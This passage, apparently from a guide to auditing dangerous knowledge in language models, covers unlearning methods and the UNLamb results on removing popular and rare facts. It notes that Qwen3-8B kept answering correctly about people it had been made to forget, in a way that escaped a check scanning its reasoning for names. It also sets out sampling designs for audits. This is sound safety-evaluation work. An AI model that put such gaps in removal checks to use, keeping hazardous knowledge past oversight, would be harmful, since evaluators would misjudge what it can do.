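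Harm may also require several facts together. Imagine ten dangerous procedures with ten essential steps each. One model gets every step of five procedures right and no steps of the other five, while another gets five steps of each procedure right. Both score 50%, but only the first could guide someone through a whole procedure. An evaluator can detect this difference by grouping questions by procedure and reporting how many procedures the model gets completely right. Li and colleagues make the related point that a model with a high score may be unable to combine the facts it gets right.

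### Removing popular and obscure facts

Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, which is called unlearning. How well unlearning works can depend on how popular the facts are.

In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built a test called UNLamb from 11,600 PopQA questions. They trained Llama models on all the facts, then tried to remove either the least popular or the most popular 10%. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The scores measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply. "Other facts" are those the model was supposed to keep.

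| Method | Rare facts (targets) | Other facts | Popular facts (targets) | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 97% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Gradient ascent | 63% | 87% | 19% | 41% |
| Negative preference optimization | 76% | 94% | 41% | 83% |
| Gradient difference | 85% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Representation misdirection | 73% | 62% | 88% | 60% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make correct answers less likely. Negative preference optimization does this relative to the original model, and gradient difference adds training on the facts the model should keep. Representation misdirection disrupts the model's internal activity on the targeted facts.

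Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove. The table supports this for the last two methods but not for the first two, which removed far more of the popular facts than of the rare ones. The finding about side effects is better supported. With gradient ascent, each point of forgetting lowered scores on other facts by about 0.7 points when the targets were popular and 0.4 when they were rare. With negative preference optimization, the drop was about 0.26 points in both cases.

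The experiment is also weaker evidence about rare facts than it seems. Before the extra training, the model scored 5% on the rarest 15% of the facts and 54% on the most popular 15%, so most of the rare knowledge the researchers removed was knowledge they had just added. A fact a model picked up from a few scattered documents years earlier might respond differently to removal.

A general benchmark would have missed most of the damage. When gradient ascent targeted popular facts, the score on the other PopQA facts fell from 99% to 41%, but accuracy on MMLU fell only from 67.0% to 65.9%.

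Maharjan and Liu used negative preference optimization to remove facts about certain people from Qwen3-8B. They then gave it multiple-choice questions that described one of these people without the name, and the model had to pick another fact about the same person. For popular people, the model still gave the name in its written reasoning 74% to 92% of the time. For obscure people, it never gave the name but still chose the right answer 60% to 90% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

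An evaluator who searched the model's reasoning for forbidden names would catch the leak for popular subjects but miss it for obscure ones. Direct questions that name the subject could miss it in both groups. Readers should give the exact percentages little weight, because each group may contain very few subjects. For instance, the result for popular technology figures is identical to the one for Elon Musk alone. Still, these findings and UNLamb together show that the results of a removal test on famous subjects may not hold for obscure ones. Evaluators should test each popularity band separately, using both questions that name the subject and questions that only describe it.

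### The case for expert-chosen questions

Experts have good reasons not to draw dangerous facts at random. Most items on a long list would be only slightly dangerous, so a random sample might include none of the worst. A complete list of dangerous facts would itself be dangerous if it leaked. Good questions are also expensive. WMDP cost more than $200,000, or about $48 a question, so 20,000 questions would cost nearly $1 million.

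An expert-chosen set is also enough to raise concern, because a model that correctly answers questions about serious hazards has that knowledge, however the experts chose the questions. But a developer who uses a low score as evidence of safety is making a claim about facts nobody tested.

An audit can combine expert judgment with random sampling. Specialists could write a private list of 20,000 short topic entries and grade each by severity. The evaluator would then test the model on the 200 gravest entries and a random 300 of the rest. If the questions get past refusals and failed recall, and the model still answers none of them, it probably knows none of the 200 gravest facts and fewer than about 200 of the others. Only the 500 tested entries would need full questions, which would cost about $24,000 at WMDP's price per question. The evaluator can publish the number of entries in each category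 without revealing any of them.

This plan misses dangers the specialists didn't list, and compiling 20,000 entries, even short ones, takes experts' time. For a quick check of a new model, an institute may only have the resources for a smaller, hand-picked set. It should then report the result as a score on those questions, not as an upper limit on what the model knows.

### What an audit report should state

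Readers can judge an audit only if they know what its questions represent. The table gives examples of what to state in an audit. The diagnosis column is based on the patient records that Jiang and colleagues used, and the hazard column on the invented list of 20,000 facts.

| Item | Audit of diagnosis | Audit of dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Patients whom this hospital's doctors will ask about | Facts that would give real help to somebody planning mass harm |
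| Frame | 10,374 published patient records | A private list of 20,000 facts, with counts by topic |
| Exclusions | Patients without a confirmed diagnosis; cases where the model gave no usable answer | Items removed as too sensitive, with counts by topic and severity |
| Popularity proxy | How common the disease is, which is undocumented for 408 of 780 diseases | Number of public papers that mention the fact |
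| Weights | Number of patients × cost of a missed diagnosis | Severity, with every one of the gravest facts tested |
| Untested parts | Diseases with no published patients; incomplete notes from a first visit | Answers with search; facts that the experts did not list |

Auditors need to name their proxy for popularity and explain why they chose it. A disease with very low prevalence, meaning that few people have it, can still appear often in text. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) measures the rarity of medical terms by how often they appear in PubMed, a database of medical papers. That count is probably closer than prevalence to what a model was trained on. A hospital planning for its own patients needs prevalence, while a researcher trying to explain a model's errors needs something like the PubMed count.

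Evaluators should report how many items they exclude. In the example with 5,000 dangerous facts, a reader who sees the 5% score also needs to know that the evaluator left out 1,000 facts to work out that the model knows between 4% and 24% of the full list.
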